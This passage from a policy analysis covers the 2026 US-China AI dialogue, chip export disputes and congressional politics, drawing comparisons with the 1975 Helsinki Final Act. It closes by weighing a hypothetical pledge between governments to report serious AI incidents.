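Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming round as the first under the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit and called the talks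 "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two governments used different names for the result. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also uses "AI". The difference is harmless, but it suggests how easily the two governments could give different accounts of a more important clause.

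The announcement left out most of the practical details. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Almost two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

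Bessent set out the administration's case in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports.

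Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises, first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

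The first version would be a large change for the United States, and opponents could attack it as disarmament. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons, and some ship defences can already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. The second version might change almost nothing, depending on what counts as major, so opponents could attack it as empty.

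### The dispute over chips

Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run advanced AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China may buy, and buyers need a licence. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead.

Nvidia and others who favour selling chips to China argue that Chinese companies will otherwise build their own industry faster, and that American firms need the revenue to stay ahead. Opponents answer that a shortage of computing power is one of the few things holding Chinese developers back, and that chips sold to companies can end up serving the army or the police. Each side could cite Bessent, who said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, but also that it was probably many years behind.

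In July 2026 three measures aimed at China moved into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bill attracts sponsors because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one section must accept it or veto the whole bill.

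*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes a scandal that then helped the sponsors. In its account, the *New York Times* reported in November that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Nash writes that Huang resigned, then returned by the end of the month after Trump vouched for him.

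*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates said the allegations made new chip laws more likely. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, spoke of a growing consensus. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists at least four bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips to prevent smuggling.

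On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills to the defence package. The Overwatch Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

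The administration has also tightened chip controls itself. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met. Beijing had also agreed to the AI dialogue in September, two months after it protested against the defence bill. Chip controls have not stopped the talks so far, though a legal ban that Trump could not lift might put them at greater risk.

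### Who has taken sides

Opponents of chip sales are easier to find than opponents of the AI dialogue. During Xi's September visit, Senate Democrats Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. By November, senior members of both parties were calling for tighter chip controls, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi wanted them before the end of the year, along with an investigation of any damage to national security, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026).

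Some conservatives disagree. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked for a "clean" defence bill that would not harm the chip industry. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took a calm view of the May summit in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), expecting future engagement to consist of "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks". That is close to Bessent's position and very different from what Reagan said about Helsinki.

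Support for the dialogue comes mainly from the administration and foreign policy specialists. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts thought the September summit useful because its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. In October, experts at the Brookings Institution discussed practical next steps. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily praised the event in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), but its praise is unlikely to win votes in Congress.

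Labour unions, human rights organisations and diaspora groups seem to have been much less prominent in this argument than senators and chip companies. In 1975, by contrast, émigré groups and the head of the AFL–CIO helped to lead the opposition. This may be because the dialogue is still too small to alarm anyone outside the field.

Polls show broad support for AI rules. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose faster development with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever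 develop it. Five per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

Neither question was about an agreement with China. Someone can want American companies to follow safety rules and still refuse to rely on a Chinese promise. The experiment by Mattes and Weeks named China as the rival, but it tested a one-sided concession, whereas an AI agreement would bind both sides. A better survey would describe a specific agreement and vary whether it included inspections and whether China also got chips. Without such a survey, nobody can say with much confidence whether a majority would support a deal.

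### Where the complaints resemble those of 1975

The usual Cold War comparison for the incident channel is the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the wider relationship as a "fragile US-China detente". The comparison with the Final Act below is this report's inference from the two records and does not come from these sources.

Critics in 1975 thought the ceremony at Helsinki helped Moscow more than any clause did, by giving it legitimacy. Critics could make a similar objection to the meetings between Trump and Xi. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two men hugged briefly in Shenzhen, and that Trump told Xi their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge."

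The language that came out of the May summit may matter more than the hug. Chinese officials promoted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" afterward, and the White House repeated it in a fact sheet, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the two governments define strategic stability differently. The West at least spent two years negotiating the Final Act's wording on frontiers before signing it in 1975.

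The charge is even weaker today, because the United States has recognised the government in Beijing since 1979 and a warning about a malfunctioning AI model doesn't confirm any country's borders.

An AI agreement with China could leave some groups feeling bargained away. Taiwanese Americans are in the position closest to that of the Baltic groups, because American support for Taiwan rests on a law and on carefully repeated statements. They could fear that a president who valued his AI agreement would stop repeating those statements. Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kongers worry instead that Washington will go easy on repression, or sell chips that make surveillance more effective, to keep the talks going.

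None of these groups has the electoral weight that Polish Americans had in 1976. Uyghur and Tibetan Americans together number only in the tens of thousands. They would need allies in Congress, where China has enough critics to provide them.

**Promises without force.** The *Wall Street Journal* dismissed the Final Act as purely symbolic. The September announcement is easier to dismiss this way because it is a few sentences long rather than sixty pages. Like Kissinger, the administration has also made the mistake of belittling its own agreement. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). By November Bessent was counting the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's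 trip to Asia, which might leave anyone who had believed Greer wondering what had changed.

**Distrust of China's promises.** Opponents of a larger agreement would probably cite the pledge Xi and Barack Obama made in September 2015 that their governments would not hack computers to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye later found that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but that the decline had begun a year before the pledge. In 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement. The episode suggests that a non-binding promise may coincide with better behaviour for a while without causing it, and that the United States can detect at least some violations that happen on American computers.

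Congress already has a body modelled on the Helsinki Commission to monitor China. It created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China in 2000, in the same law that opened the way to permanent normal trade with China and so ended the yearly reviews under Jackson's amendment. Members could no longer threaten to withhold normal trade, but they gained a permanent right to examine China's conduct, a bargain similar to the one that produced the Helsinki Commission in 1976. The China commission deals with human rights and the rule of law, not AI safety.

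Congress also has a stronger right to information about international agreements than it had in 1975. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the text of such agreements, and in 2022 Congress extended the law to significant non-binding ones. Members of Congress have a strong case for seeing the understanding on military AI if officials write it down, but there may be no text to send if it exists only as a conversation between two leaders.

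### Where the two cases differ

Ford could tell Americans in 1975 that the Final Act required nothing of them that they were not already doing. A president could not say the same of a serious AI agreement. If it limited the size of training runs, required outside tests before release or restricted autonomous weapons, American companies and the armed forces would have to change their plans. They would join the opposition for practical reasons, and they have far more money and better access to Congress than the Joint Baltic committee had.

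Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control of the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In 1975 the West wanted stronger human rights provisions and Moscow resisted. On AI, Beijing is publicly asking for more rules and Washington for fewer, so an American president could end up signing an agreement that looks like a Chinese idea.

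A real limit on American AI would also make the agreement more valuable if it works, because it would restrain China too. Supporters could then name what the United States had gained, which Ford's officials found hard to do in 1975.

Congress also has more power over this bargain than it had in 1975, because China's leaders want easier access to technology, which Congress can deny by law. It could not withhold the ceremony that Moscow wanted. The trade boards set up in May avoid the problem by leaving chips, AI and Taiwan "outside the room", in CFR's phrase. But a president who later wanted to offer chips in exchange for limits on AI might find that Congress had already forbidden it for 18 months. The restrictions could also help a president negotiate, if the law allows him to lift them in exchange for concessions.

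An AI agreement is harder to verify than most of the Final Act was. When a Soviet court jailed a dissident, his family knew, and the Moscow Helsinki Group could record his name. If a Chinese company trained a forbidden model, perhaps a few hundred engineers would know about the training. The code and machines would look ordinary, so even these engineers might not be able to tell that it violated the agreement. Those who could tell would face great danger if they reported it.

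Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings and power lines, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. The kind of tracking devices that supporters of the Chip Security Act want could show where some chips are. Finding out what the chips are doing would require more equipment or inspectors, and both sides would worry about their secrets being stolen. Outsiders can test a model after a company releases it, but the dangerous part of its development may be over by then.

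Technical verification would be a partial substitute for the guarantees Solzhenitsyn demanded, useful for promises about machines and nearly useless for promises about intentions.

The most serious difference between Helsinki and an AI agreement may be time. The first formal review of the Final Act began 26 months after the signing, and its supporters could wait that long because the Soviet system changed slowly. An AI agreement on the same schedule would apply to models several generations old by its first review, and a definition based on today's computing power could be useless. The talks have moved faster since May than the Helsinki process did, with leaders meeting in May, September and November and another meeting due in Miami in December. But that speed leaves less time to consult Congress, and Ford suffered for consulting it too little.

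Trump cannot run for president again, so no rival can threaten his nomination as Reagan threatened Ford's in 1976. He also has a stronger reputation for toughness than Ford had, which the research on hawks suggests should help him. The Republican candidates of 2028 have no such protection, and if an agreement became unpopular, they would have the same reason to attack it that Reagan had. A successor could also quickly abandon a non-binding promise.

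### A pledge to report serious AI incidents

Suppose Washington and Beijing filled the gap in the September announcement with one non-binding sentence, under which each government would notify the other within 72 hours of confirming that an AI system on its territory had escaped its operator's control or caused serious damage across a border.

Before one government could warn the other, a company would have to notice the incident and tell its own government, and officials would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report. The American process is weak at the point where the company tells the government, because no general federal law requires AI developers to report such incidents. California has required large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents since January 2026, but usually allows them 15 days. If Washington depended on that law and then used its full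 72 hours, Beijing could learn of an escaped model 18 days after its developer did.

Chinese rules already require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Beijing would therefore probably learn of many incidents in time, but it might not pass the information on.

A simple calculation shows which ones it might conceal. Let c be the embarrassment and other costs of admitting an incident, p the chance that the other side will discover it anyway, and d the extra damage from being caught hiding it. Leaving aside any wish for help, a government gains by reporting when

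c < p × d

If admitting an incident does a government 10 units of harm and being caught hiding it does 30, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery is above one third. If a model attacked computers in California, the chance would be well above that. If engineers contained an escape inside one building and the chance of discovery was 5 per cent, the government would have no such reason to report, since the expected harm from hiding it would be only 1.5 units (0.05 × 30). The numbers are invented, but the Soviet government behaved similarly in April 1986, when it admitted the Chernobyl accident two days late, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

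The pledge would therefore work best for incidents that the United States had some chance of discovering anyway. Even then, an early warning could save days of investigation, and a government that received one would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

These are the objections it would probably meet, with the concessions a president could offer:

| Who would object | Likely objection | Possible concession |
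|---|---|---|
| Critics of China in both parties | Americans will report honestly and China will not | A review after one year, a right to suspend reports, and a statement that China gets no chips in return |
| AI companies | Reports will expose trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses | Limit the warning to what happened, whether it is spreading and how to defend against it |
| Opponents of regulation | The pledge will bring in compulsory reporting | Begin with reports that companies make voluntarily or under existing law |
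| The armed forces and intelligence agencies | Beijing will learn about secret systems | Handle military incidents through separate crisis channels |
| Human rights groups | China will treat forbidden political speech as an "incident" | Exclude the content of speech and any personal data about users |
| Taiwanese Americans | Washington will avoid offending Beijing to keep the channel open | A public assurance that policy on Taiwan is unchanged |

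The United States should insist that reports of AI safety failures exclude political speech. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese officials could count a chatbot's discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre as a safety failure. Human rights groups would be right to object if the American government accepted or sent such reports. The president would give up almost nothing by offering the Taiwan assurance, but after Ford's experience at Andrews he should offer it only if he is willing to repeat it.

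Some concessions would weaken the pledge. Excluding military systems would leave out some of the most dangerous accidents, although the two governments agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Voluntary reporting would please companies and opponents of regulation, but Washington could not promise that it knew about American incidents. Critics of China might well object to that too, because Beijing could accuse the United States of cheating when an American company had simply not reported an incident.

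The most determined critics would want to know that China was keeping the pledge before the United States sent anything useful. No president could satisfy them completely, since one country has to send the first warning. A trial exchange with invented incidents would be a reasonable first step, because it would show whether anyone answered. This is a real concern because in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

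A congressional monitor with the Helsinki Commission's power to summon witnesses and documents could check that the American side had staffed the channel, that companies had told the government what the law required, and that officials had sent warnings on time. With security clearances and a few engineers, it could also compare China's warnings with attacks that American companies and agencies had found themselves. If investigators traced five serious incidents to systems in China and Beijing had reported only one, Congress would have good evidence that the pledge was failing.

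If China reported no incidents for a year, Congress would learn little from that. Chinese developers might have had no serious incidents, officials might be using a higher threshold for reporting, or China might be hiding something. Congress cannot enforce a subpoena in a Chinese data centre, and it would have few sources there comparable to the emigrants and prisoners' families who informed the Helsinki Commission. American intelligence agencies might know more, but they would often refuse to let Congress publish it.

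Publicity, the Helsinki Commission's main tool, could also discourage warnings under an AI agreement. A Chinese official whose first warning is read out at a televised hearing may not send a second, and an American company could react the same way. The monitor would probably do better to publish the number and dates of warnings, examine their contents in private, and accuse Beijing publicly only when it has concealed an incident.
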